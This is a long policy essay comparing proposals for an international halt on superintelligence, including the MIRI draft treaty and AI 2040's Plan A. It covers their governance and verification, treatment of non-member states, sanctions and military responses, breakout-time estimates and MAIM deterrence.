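The MIRI draft puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. Both must agree before the council can adopt a budget, order a short-notice inspection or appoint the Director-General, who runs the technical body. The technical body tracks chips, tests models and updates the rules, but either country can veto its decisions. It must also pass everything it learns to both governments unfiltered, so each can judge for itself whether the other is complying.

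Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers because the United States and China lead in AI and because a small group can change the rules faster. If changes require unanimity and each member independently backs a sensible change with a probability of 90%, a council of two would approve it 81% of the time, a council of five 59% and a council of ten 35%. Larger bodies usually avoid this problem by majority voting, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let other countries outvote it on something this important.

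The vetoes cause trouble when the United States or China is the suspect. Suppose China thinks the United States is hiding chips at a military site. China can ask for an inspection, but the council approves inspections by consensus, so the United States could refuse. The inspected country also has to approve the inspectors. The United States could block a ruling that it had broken the agreement in the same way. MIRI describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator", which is plausible in a dispute between Brazil and France but not when a council member is accused. China would still have its own intelligence, and an American refusal would look suspicious, but the council couldn't act on either without American consent.

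The draft's deadlines for disputes are short by diplomatic standards. A country that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Once the council orders an inspection, the country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the draft's training limit in about three hours, well before any of these deadlines.

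### Changing the limits in a hurry

Limits on computing become less effective as methods improve, so somebody must be able to lower them without renegotiating the treaty. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body can revise most limits and definitions unless a council member vetoes the change. In an emergency, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the 16-chip rule or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The draft is unclear about whether one member could veto the change sooner. If so, emergency changes would stand only when no member objected.

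The emergency power is more useful against a sudden discovery like the transformer than against steady progress, which hardly requires it. Even if methods improve ninefold in a year, a given amount of computing goes only about 20% further after a month, and the normal procedure could deal with that. But enforcing a lower limit takes much longer than setting it. If the Director-General cut the 16-chip limit to four chips, many university laboratories would be in breach overnight, and inspectors would need far more than 30 days to find all their machines.

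The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes to its lists of chemicals, but even that can be slow. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok, a nerve agent that the lists did not name. The treaty's members agreed to add Novichoks in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. The delay did little harm because the treaty already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. If an AI agreement took two years to respond to a new training method, it could be useless by the time it changed.

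Larger changes to the MIRI draft require an amendment, which the United States and China can adopt by themselves. Other countries may suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote. By contrast, an amendment to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) needs the support of a majority of its members, including all the recognised nuclear powers, and binds only the countries that ratify it. Its members have never amended it. The MIRI draft would be much easier to amend, but only because most of its members couldn't vote on the changes.

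### What real inspectorates can compel

Three arms control systems offer some evidence about how such institutions behave. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

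| System | Who decides | What members must accept | What it can't force |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | A board of 35 countries, usually by majority | Regular inspection of declared material in countries that have renounced nuclear weapons | Entry to an undeclared site |
| OPCW | A council of 41 countries, usually by two-thirds | Inspected destruction of declared weapons and, in principle, a visit to any site | Honest declarations |
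| INF Treaty | The two governments, by agreement | Short-notice visits to listed sites | A ruling that either side rejects |
| MIRI draft | The US and China, by agreement | Monitoring of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | An inspection or ruling that either power vetoes |

Scher and colleagues say that their council emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors. The IAEA is very good at monitoring what countries declare, with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals across more than 700 facilities, but it has much more trouble with what they hide. In 1993, after other governments shared intelligence with it, the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites in North Korea. Its standard safeguards agreement provides for access to extra sites "in agreement with the State", and North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The board could only refer the matter to the United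 Nations Security Council, and North Korea went on to test a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The IAEA is also an awkward precedent because Article III of the NPT requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, accept inspections only at civilian sites that they volunteer. An AI agreement would need its strictest inspections in the United States and China, where most frontier developers are. The IAEA's record is good evidence that great powers will support inspections of other countries, but much weaker evidence that they will accept such inspections themselves.

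Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and lets any member request an inspection of "any facility or location" in another member's territory. The OPCW's council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Under the MIRI draft, an inspection goes ahead only if both powers agree. The MIRI council couldn't copy the OPCW's voting rule, because nobody would be left to vote if the United States or China accused the other. But negotiators could still make inspection the default by letting every request proceed, up to a yearly quota. The draft already caps these inspections at 20 a year in each country, which would limit harassment.

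A right to inspect is useful only if governments are willing to use it. In the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection. Syria joined in 2013 and destroyed its declared stockpile under international supervision, but OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that its air force had carried out further chemical attacks. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights. The suspension embarrassed Syria but was far too late and too mild to prevent the attacks.

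The MIRI draft most resembles the INF Treaty, under which the superpowers inspected each other directly, without a neutral agency. American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory for years, and the two sides verifiably destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. Disputes went to a joint commission in which neither side could outvote the other. This arrangement worked while both sides wanted the treaty. The United States formally accused Russia of violating it in 2014 and withdrew in 2019 with the dispute unresolved.

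Missiles are also easier to regulate than AI in ways that affect these institutions. A missile limit can stay the same for decades, so inspectors only have to count, but an AI authority would constantly have to decide which new methods to allow. Destroying one copy of a model also doesn't remove the threat, as destroying a missile does, if other copies exist. And most AI sites belong to private companies, so the chemical industry, where OPCW inspectors regularly visit commercial plants, is a better comparison than an army.

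### Plan A as "half of a deal"

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* faults Plan A for lacking decision procedures and says that it "contains only half of a deal". It quotes a scene that the plan sets in 2031, in which a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new skills after its release. Continual learning could be very profitable, but it would also undermine safety tests done before release. Chinese regulators consider it fine, while American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

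The critic objects that two governments can already argue without a treaty. An agreement is supposed to narrow what they bargain over and give them a way to settle the rest. Each side would also hesitate to sign without knowing what would happen between the first complaint and Plan A's ultimate deterrent, the destruction of its data centres. The critic doubts that the missing procedure is just an oversight, because any tiebreaker acceptable to either the United States or China would tend to be unacceptable to the other.

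A Plan A co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well. The co-author would gladly adopt a better institution if anyone proposed one, and argued that even loosely structured talks, backed by open research and the threat of destruction, would be a big improvement on the present. The critic answered that the lack of structure would keep governments from signing. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show both sides that missiles are in the air. With AI, the equivalent warning would come from a panel of experts, who are well known for disagreeing.

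Both have a point. The critic's example of a better system is the World Trade Organization's procedure for settling disputes, in which a country could not veto a ruling against itself. It worked for more than two decades, but its appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. The MIRI council might also stop functioning if the two powers couldn't agree on a Director-General. Formal procedures help countries cooperate when they mostly want to, but they don't remove the need for goodwill.

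The MIRI draft is at least safer when the two powers are deadlocked. Medium-sized training runs may use only methods on an approved list, so a disputed method stays illegal. In Plan A, once training has resumed, a method seems to stay legal until enough powerful countries agree to ban it, so the Chinese company could carry on with continual learning while the presidents argued. Plan A could instead suspend any method that either power's regulators considered dangerous. Each country could then hold up the other's discoveries, so the suspension would need a time limit and somebody to review it.

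### Countries without a seat

About 190 countries could have duties under the MIRI agreement but no vote on its rules. An Indian university, for example, would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors to train a medium-sized model. The council may invite selected countries to its discussions and show them sensitive information, and Scher and colleagues expect it might later admit powerful states or those with specific leverage over AI. The Netherlands would be an obvious candidate, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of some machines that advanced chip factories need. But unless the council changed its voting rule, every new member would add a veto.

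Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, but China claims the island and would almost certainly oppose letting it join as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following a nuclear precedent. Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement would let inspectors into Taiwan's chip factories, but it wouldn't give Taiwan a say in the rules for its most important industry.

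In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, would give the public a role instead of relying only on governments. They see the AI race as an assurance game, in which the players need verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators who are engaged by the companies and use the companies' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

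In a typical citizens' assembly, ordinary people chosen by lottery hear from experts, discuss an issue and make recommendations. In 2021, a Global Assembly of about 100 people from around the world did this for climate change, but governments had no obligation to follow its advice. Members of such an assembly are unlikely to own an AI company, and lobbyists can't court them before the draw. However, the US and Chinese governments might not trust them. A random sample of 1,000 people from the world's population would include roughly 170 from China and 40 from the United States. The Chinese members might also be reluctant to oppose their government because they would have to go home afterwards.

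An assembly would be too slow to decide whether a suspicious training run should stop immediately. *what an ai citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that the members could instead set limits before an emergency on what officials may do, and judge afterwards whether the officials had acted legitimately. Under the MIRI draft, for example, an assembly could recommend how the Director-General should use the 30-day emergency power and later review each use. This would give people in countries without a seat some influence and wouldn't require either great power to give up its veto.

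### Oversight and authoritarian rule

A system for watching chips and researchers could also help governments control their citizens. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that centralised data centres, monitored training and the tracking of researchers create opportunities for abuse. Their draft provides for interviews with researchers, in which a scientist who had fled China might be questioned by the Chinese government. The draft allows a researcher's home state to supervise the interview to prevent misconduct, but this offers little protection if the home state is the one the researcher fears. The draft does offer asylum to whistleblowers.

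Plan A could also reduce ordinary users' privacy. According to the same critique, governments could physically tap the traffic of nearly every AI data centre and read it as plain text, at a time when people use AI for business, politics and almost everything else. Under the plan, at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide would have a guarantee that companies keep no record of users' conversations. Another 100 million could have a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and up to 100 billion would have none. If the world reached those caps, 99.9% of its AI computing would have no such protection. Today's stock of roughly 20 million would fit within the second cap, so the loss of privacy would depend on how much computing the world built.

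The Plan A author answered that the plan would still work well enough with far more private computing, and that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI. A commenter asked why China would agree to Plan A with privacy protections when it could agree to Plan A without them. On this argument, every plan that spreads power has a similar version in which the governments running it keep the power for themselves, and those governments do the negotiating. Another reply said that power can be more or less concentrated, and that a consortium of several governments, some of them democratic, is much less bad than one global dictator.

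Scher and colleagues respond to the worry that their agreement could enable authoritarianism by comparing it with an unregulated race. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight and few ways to stop them from making their rule permanent. *AI 2040* makes a similar prediction. A halt would give societies time to create safeguards first. Scher and colleagues would also limit abuse of the agreement itself by defining its powers narrowly, sharing control among countries and making it more transparent.

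This is a good answer to someone who expects a company to control superintelligence. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone is on track to do so, and think the race is more likely to kill everyone than to produce a dictator. For readers who agree, the risk of extinction is already a stronger reason to support a halt. Readers who think that AI will stay controllable and that several companies will keep pace with one another have less reason to fear that the race will produce a dictator, and may see decades of new government powers as the greater danger.

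### When the restrictions would end

The fifteen articles of the MIRI draft contain no conditions for lifting the ban. The agreement has unlimited duration, so the restrictions would continue until the council changed them. In the paper that accompanies the draft, Scher and colleagues suggest some possible conditions:

- Alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in their field.
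- Experts have reached an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- A globally monitored project is ready to develop AI with due caution.

They add that leaders may also want solutions to problems such as unemployment, concentrated power and geopolitical instability.

A halt makes it hard to show that the alignment condition has been met. Researchers could test their methods only on models that the agreement allows, and Scher and colleagues think the hardest problems will appear only in far more capable ones. Ten years of good results with small models might therefore prove very little. The draft partly addresses this by letting the technical body authorise runs above the limit for purposes such as safety evaluations. The body could raise the limit in small steps and check each time whether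 the methods still worked, but each step would bring people closer to the systems that the halt is supposed to prevent.

The monitored project would need its own rules for stopping. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes formal checkpoints where the project would have to present a safety case before starting the next stage. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and a board that includes technical experts would have binding authority. With a single project, nobody would need to rush through a checkpoint to beat a rival. But its leaders would control a very powerful system, so a government that feared concentrated power would want a seat on the board.

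Plan A would allow training to resume much sooner. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China reach their deal in 2029. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, explains that the consortium quickly becomes confident in its safeguards and starts advancing AI capabilities again in January 2030. The consortium mainly has to trust that it can prevent theft of the model weights and other dangerous uses of the technology; it doesn't have to solve alignment by then. Larsen says that the date isn't essential and that the pause could last longer if the safeguards were obviously inadequate. The plan depends to some extent on everyone eventually agreeing about whether thieves could steal the weights.

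Supporters of a longer halt have suggested other conditions for ending it. Larsen's examples are progress in alignment, lie detectors, more intelligent humans and "human uploads" (human minds running on computers). The last two might take generations. *A short summary of ai 2040 plan a* describes the best kind of halt as one that would give the world several years to plan a safe path and then allow development to resume. A time limit is the easiest condition to check, but it could expire before anyone has a safe plan.

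### Who judges that the conditions are met

Because the MIRI council works by consensus, the ban could end only if the United States and China both agreed, which protects against one government's wishful thinking. A country that expects to win a new race has a reason to accept the evidence for safety, while its rival has a reason to keep asking for more. Companies would want the ban lifted so they could sell better models, and the technical body's staff might want it kept because they could lose their jobs. Governments could reduce these biases by choosing the judges and the tests before they knew which country would benefit.

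Two separate expert panels would catch more mistakes than one. Suppose an alignment method doesn't work, but each country's panel has a 20% chance of wrongly approving it. If their mistakes are independent, both panels approve it only 4% of the time. Over ten reviews, the chance that both approve it in at least one review rises to 34% (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34). The real figure could be higher, because American and Chinese experts read the same research and would tend to make the same mistakes. A long halt therefore needs a standard of evidence that doesn't weaken each time impatient governments request another review.

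If one power wants to resume and the other refuses, the restrictions remain in force. The country that wants to resume can withdraw with 12 months' notice, but only if it first gives up or disables its large chip clusters, so withdrawing would not legally let it build what it wanted. A government that strongly disagreed might cheat or ignore that rule. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement may not last as long as it needs to. If leaders suspected that a secret project was close to superintelligence, they might have to choose between trusting the agreement to stop it and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves, whether or not anyone had met the conditions.

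## Dealing with violations and with states outside the agreement

Some countries will almost certainly stay outside an agreement at first, and some members may later cheat or leave. Scher and colleagues write that a halt has to cover every country, because superintelligence would threaten everyone wherever it was built. Few treaties cover every country. The NPT has about 190 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India and Pakistan built nuclear weapons, Israel almost certainly has them, and North Korea left the treaty and tested its own. The world has survived these four exceptions so far, but a single exception to a halt on superintelligence might be enough to kill everyone.

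### Containing countries that don't join

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, still thinks an agreement can work even if some countries don't join. It argues that a coalition needs the countries that own many AI chips or can make them, and that it could then keep chips from everyone else. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all AI processors, using machines that only one Dutch company can supply, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. The chips that non-members already own would gradually break or become obsolete. They could still rent computing power inside the coalition, but inspectors would monitor those data centres, and members could stop renting to non-members.

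Suppose a non-member has 1,000 H100s, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second. It would need about three years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only 12 days to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴. Denying it more chips would therefore keep it well behind today's frontier, but would not prevent it from exceeding the limit that members accept.

A country with few chips can also cause trouble by attracting AI researchers, hosting work that members have banned, or selling AI services more cheaply because its companies skip the safety rules. The draft forbids members to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere, and the MIRI team wants researchers to risk arrest if they move abroad to continue it. The team concedes that better methods could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, but expects this to take a country with little computing power many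 years. If methods improved threefold a year, after three years 1,000 chips could do work that takes 27,000 today. An isolated country would probably improve more slowly, unless it could steal better methods or read about them.

### Chinese chips, smuggling and free models

The argument depends heavily on China being a member. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese memory alone, the figure could stay around 1% through 2028. Huawei's chips would also remain three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, expects all Chinese vendors together to ship 2.123 million high-end AI chips in 2026, 136% more than in 2025, and to reach about 13% of the world market. The two estimates differ partly because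 DIGITIMES covers the whole Chinese industry and each Huawei chip is less powerful than a current Nvidia one.

Memory limits China more than processors do. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would be able to make tens of millions of Huawei processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. Revenue at CXMT, China's leading memory maker, rose 613% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*. Part of that increase came from higher prices, and the figure includes ordinary memory, so it doesn't show that memory will soon stop being the bottleneck.

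A coalition without China could slow Chinese AI considerably but couldn't contain it, because Chinese companies can already train large models on the chips they have. The delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model on 50,000 Chinese chips, and China Telecom used 8,192 Huawei chips for a model with 285 billion weights, according to the Korean news report *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* (정, 2026). Even if each of Meituan's chips did only a quarter of an H100's work, a cluster of that size could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three months. Chinese companies are still short of chips, though. The founder of the startup MiniMax called the shortage the biggest constraint on the company's M4 model, which he rated 50 out of 100.

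Smuggling involving small countries can be a serious problem even if it diverts only a small percentage of chips. If 1% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide leaked out of the coalition, the loss would equal 160,000 H100s, enough to fill a very large data centre. Companies can also get around controls through ordinary commerce. Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million processors made by TSMC despite American restrictions, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported by The Decoder.

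Export controls can't take back a model that anyone can download, so a non-member could run the best open-weight models, and train them further, without breaking any promise. The MIRI team replies that a state without many modern chips couldn't run them at a competitive cost. That would deter a company, but a government that wanted a few thousand AIs to do research might not care about the cost.

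Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, offers a partial answer in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview about Plan A. He argues that if 100,000 hidden chips were enough to build superintelligence in two years, the leading companies, which have far more, could probably do it in a few months. Anyone who thinks small projects are too dangerous to contain should therefore be even more worried about the race already under way. This is a good reply to someone who prefers the race, but it doesn't solve the problem for a halt meant to last decades, and Kokotajlo accepts that a small secret project could do a great deal in that time.

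### Incentives, export controls and sanctions

The mildest response is to make membership attractive. The MIRI team proposes giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters and helping poorer countries pay for monitoring. Countries can promise these benefits in the treaty, as the NPT promises help with peaceful nuclear energy. In 1994 the United States offered North Korea fuel oil and two power reactors if it froze its plutonium programme. The freeze held for eight years, but the deal collapsed in 2002 with the reactors unfinished.

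Incentives are unlikely to start a war, but they can strengthen a country that later violates the agreement. A country could join, build up a chip industry with the coalition's help and then leave. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that members could normally buy chips from one another, but would need consent from both the United States and China to sell chip-making machines.

Export controls are the next step. Governments can impose them under their own laws, and world trade rules have an exception for essential security interests. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc, including semiconductors, through a committee called CoCom. Soviet computing fell years behind, but some controlled goods still got through. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union machine tools that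 helped it build quieter submarines.

The American controls on China have had similarly mixed results. They have left Chinese developers short of computing power but have also given Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive says the company's share of the Chinese market has "dropped to zero", according to Tom's Hardware. In November 2026 the United States extended its restrictions to some overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies (Chen, 2026, *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*). Shares in China's AI chip suppliers then surged, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026). A threat to cut off chips works best before anyone carries it out, because a country that has already lost its supplier has less to lose.

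Export controls can provoke retaliation. China has answered American chip restrictions by limiting exports of rare earths and other materials that manufacturers need. The response can also be far more severe, as when the United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941 and Japan's leaders decided to go to war before their reserves ran out. A government that expects its chips to become obsolete could likewise feel pressure to use them soon.

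Broader sanctions can freeze a country's assets, block its trade and deny visas to its officials. Any government can impose its own, but only the United Nations Security Council can require every UN member to take part. It did so after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, even though North Korea had already left the NPT. Leaving an AI agreement wouldn't protect a country either, since the Council's power comes from the UN Charter. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto sanctions, so the Council would be useless against any of them and perhaps against their allies.

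North Korea tested five more bombs despite the sanctions. Sanctions did help persuade Iran to accept strict nuclear limits in 2015 in exchange for relief, but the deal barely lasted two years, as Astral Codex Ten points out. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran then enriched far more uranium than the deal had allowed. Sanctions are a better bargaining tool if the target believes that complying will end them. They also work slowly, and a government that expected them might speed up its AI project to finish before they hurt.

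### Sabotage and military force

The MIRI draft allows members to go further if there is "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. Its "Protective Actions" include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, members must first try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. A country that acts must explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Members promise not to retaliate against measured actions that follow these rules.

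Scher and colleagues base these powers on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but a training run isn't an armed attack. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but few would extend this to a technology that might become dangerous in a year. Members could agree among themselves how to treat such a strike, but a treaty can't take away the rights of a country that never signed it. The Security Council could make the use of force legal by authorising it, unless a permanent member used its veto to protect the target.

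The draft would also let a single country judge the evidence and attack before anyone else reviewed its decision. The Executive Council would examine the case afterwards, but the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself.

The best-known act of sabotage against a weapons programme is Stuxnet, software that reportedly came from the United States and Israel and destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and continued its programme. Sabotage has the advantage that the attacker can deny it and the victim may be able to avoid a public confrontation. But Stuxnet also spread to computers outside Iran, and a victim that isn't sure who attacked it might retaliate against the wrong country.

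Military strikes have done more damage, but they have often led to a loss of inspections. In 1981 Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor. The Security Council unanimously condemned the strike, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret weapons programme. In 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing inspectors, who then stayed out for almost four years. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer account for Iran's enriched uranium. Losing inspections would do more harm to an AI agreement, because a strike could destroy a data centre but not a copy of the model weights that somebody had already moved, and without inspectors nobody would know where to look for that copy.

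The location of a data centre matters as much as the legal case for bombing it. A coalition could probably bomb one in a small country without starting a larger war, but a strike on one in Russia, China or the United States could lead to a nuclear exchange. The threat is therefore least believable against the countries most able to build superintelligence.

### How quickly a country could break out

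The time available for these responses depends on breakout time, which is how long a country that openly abandons the agreement needs to build a prohibited system. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy. American officials estimated that Iran needed two or three months to produce enough uranium for one bomb before the 2015 deal, and about a year under it. They thought a year was long enough for other countries to notice and act.

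For AI, the simplest calculation divides the size of a training run by the speed of the chips. The largest data centres in 2025 held "hundreds of thousands" of AI chips, according to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*. Take a declared site at the low end of that range, with 200,000 chips as fast as an H100. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second on each chip, the time for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is

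10²⁶ ÷ (200,000 × 10¹⁵) = 500,000 seconds, or a little under six days.

A government that left the agreement could use more than one site. If about 16 million H100-equivalents are running worldwide, and the United States has 80% of them and China 8%, the times are as follows.

| Chips in use | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site with 200,000 | 6 days | 8 weeks | 19 months |
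| China's 1.3 million | 22 hours | 9 days | 3 months |
| The United States' 12.8 million | 2 hours | 22 hours | 9 days |

The last two rows understate the time a violator would need, because no one could make a whole country's chips work together without losing speed. If inspectors had removed the fast networks, engineers would have to reinstall them first. Developers also need experiments before a large run. If these used nine times as much computing as the run itself, the six days at the single site would become two months. But many data centres now use chips several times faster than an H100, which would shorten the run. Nobody knows how large a run superintelligence would take, or whether it would need a new run at all.

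Inspectors at a declared site would probably notice within hours if its owner expelled them or reconnected the machines. Other governments would then have between a few days and a few months to agree on what had happened and respond. In June 2025 the United States joined Israel's attack on Iran nine days after it began, although both countries had studied the target for decades.

### Buying more time to respond

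There are several ways to lengthen breakout time, and each would give up something the members want.

| Option | Time it could add | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the number of chips | Halving the chips doubles the time | Less computing for everyone | Better methods use up the gain |
| Dismantle chips and factories | A decade or more | Nearly all large-scale AI services | Hidden chips become far more valuable |
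| Let rivals switch chips off | As long as the locks hold | Dependence on a rival | Someone may find a way around the locks |
| Put new data centres within a rival's reach | As long as it takes to replace the chips | Exposure to seizure or attack | The rival may not act |

The MIRI draft would let the Executive Council limit annual chip production. Since AI chips usually stay useful for only a few years, a low limit would shrink the world's stock without anyone destroying working chips. But to keep a hidden project from finishing a 10²⁶ run within a year this way, a country's entire stock would have to be no more than 3,200 chips. For a 10²⁸ run, the limit would be about 320,000, which is at least imaginable. Chip limits are therefore much more useful if superintelligence requires a very large run.

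Negotiators would also have to agree on each country's share of the chips. A limit that preserved today's proportions would leave the United States with ten times as much computing power as China. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman expects Beijing to regard any deal that preserves a decisive American advantage as "technologically enforced containment".

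Dismantling the chips and the factories would give other countries the most time to respond. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the industry, long enough for the others to try every peaceful option. They decided against dismantling because they think inspectors can make existing chips safe enough to keep using. Dismantling would also make cheating more rewarding. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips is about 0.6% of the 16 million now running, but if everyone else had destroyed theirs, it would be the most powerful AI cluster in the world.

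Kill switches would let everyone keep their chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could each install a device that could permanently shut down the other's clusters, or that new chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. In Plan A, American chips would need a regular code from China, and Chinese chips one from the United States. Kill switches could stop a breakout within minutes and without bloodshed. But each government would worry that the other had secretly disabled the switches, or that hackers might use them to shut down its economy.

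Kokotajlo therefore also recommends a cruder safeguard from Plan A, which would put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. He would rather have troops cross into Mongolia than missiles land outside Washington, and he hopes the arrangement would be "an off-ramp from World War III". If Canada refused, he would find another country, and he expects several would accept in return for money, a share of the data centres or influence over AI.

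He also wants destruction to hurt the country that orders it. Otherwise, governments might threaten it in every tariff dispute. But this strengthens Tom Davidson's objection that a country might let a violation pass to save its own data centres. When 80,000 Hours put this to Kokotajlo, he agreed that it could happen. In his example, a new American president trusts a promising but unproven safety method and starts recursive self-improvement, and the other countries don't dare to respond. He argues that they would have acted if they had been frightened enough, so the danger would be moderate. But even if the danger were very high, they might hold back because it was disputed, while the harm to themselves from responding was certain.

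Davidson, in the Forethought essay, also raises two problems. First, the owner could fly in troops to defend its data centres, so each side would have to keep its forces far from its own machines. Second, the arrangement gets harder with three powers. If Europe put some data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy the ones within Chinese reach, and Europe and China could cheat together.

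Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could destroy the data centres automatically when they detected a violation. This would make the threat believable, but one false alarm could wreck much of the world economy before anyone checked it. Destroying the data centres would also delay a violator for only a limited time if its chip factories survived. Tom's Hardware reports a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei processor, while TSMC takes about three for similar technology. A violator with its own factories could have its first new chips within a year.

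### Deterrence without an agreement

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, relies on threats of sabotage and does not require a treaty. It argues that whoever alone controlled superintelligence might dominate everyone else. Rivals would therefore see an attempt to build it as a threat to their survival and would sabotage the project, first by secretly degrading its training runs and, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. Each government would expect this and so would not try. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

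"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the leading AI powers are already in a state of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each can deter the others from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their projects, because a large AI project is much easier to sabotage than to protect. It recommends that governments make MAIM more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate and by building data centres away from cities. If no government could race ahead without being sabotaged, each would have to develop AI on terms its rivals could accept, and probably more slowly.

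Critics doubt that governments would know when to act, because AI improves in small steps and gives no signal as clear as a missile launch. A rival might strike too early or too late. MAIM's supporters can point to a fully automated cycle of AI research as the step to prevent. By late 2026, however, AI was already doing much of the research at leading companies, and no government had publicly called this unacceptable. Outsiders can't tell whether governments don't yet see it as a threat to their survival or are acting in secret.

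Another objection is that sabotage may delay a project by only a few weeks, after which the victim rebuilds with better security. The attacker then has to strike again, harder each time, against a country that may have nuclear weapons. Placing data centres in remote areas would reduce deaths, but the attack would still be an act of war.

Some critics also question whether superintelligence would be decisive enough to justify such risks. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, which defends MAIM, replies that a monopoly on power would probably require a way to defeat nuclear deterrence, which it calls "a high bar" but thinks could happen in several ways. The paper agrees that threats won't reliably stop terrorists or other non-state groups, and proposes keeping large amounts of computing power from them. It argues that powerful countries should be willing to help because they benefit from each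 other's controls, as the United States does when Russia keeps track of its own nuclear material.

MAIM is also a weak defence against a shared mistake. If the American and Chinese governments both wrongly believed that an AI was safe, neither would have a reason to sabotage it. The MIRI draft relies on threats of force too, and Scher and colleagues call deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". But because the draft sets a training limit, every government would know in advance which projects could provoke an attack. Under MAIM, each government would set its own limit, and its rivals might learn what it was only after exceeding it.

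## Getting the United States, China and other states to agree

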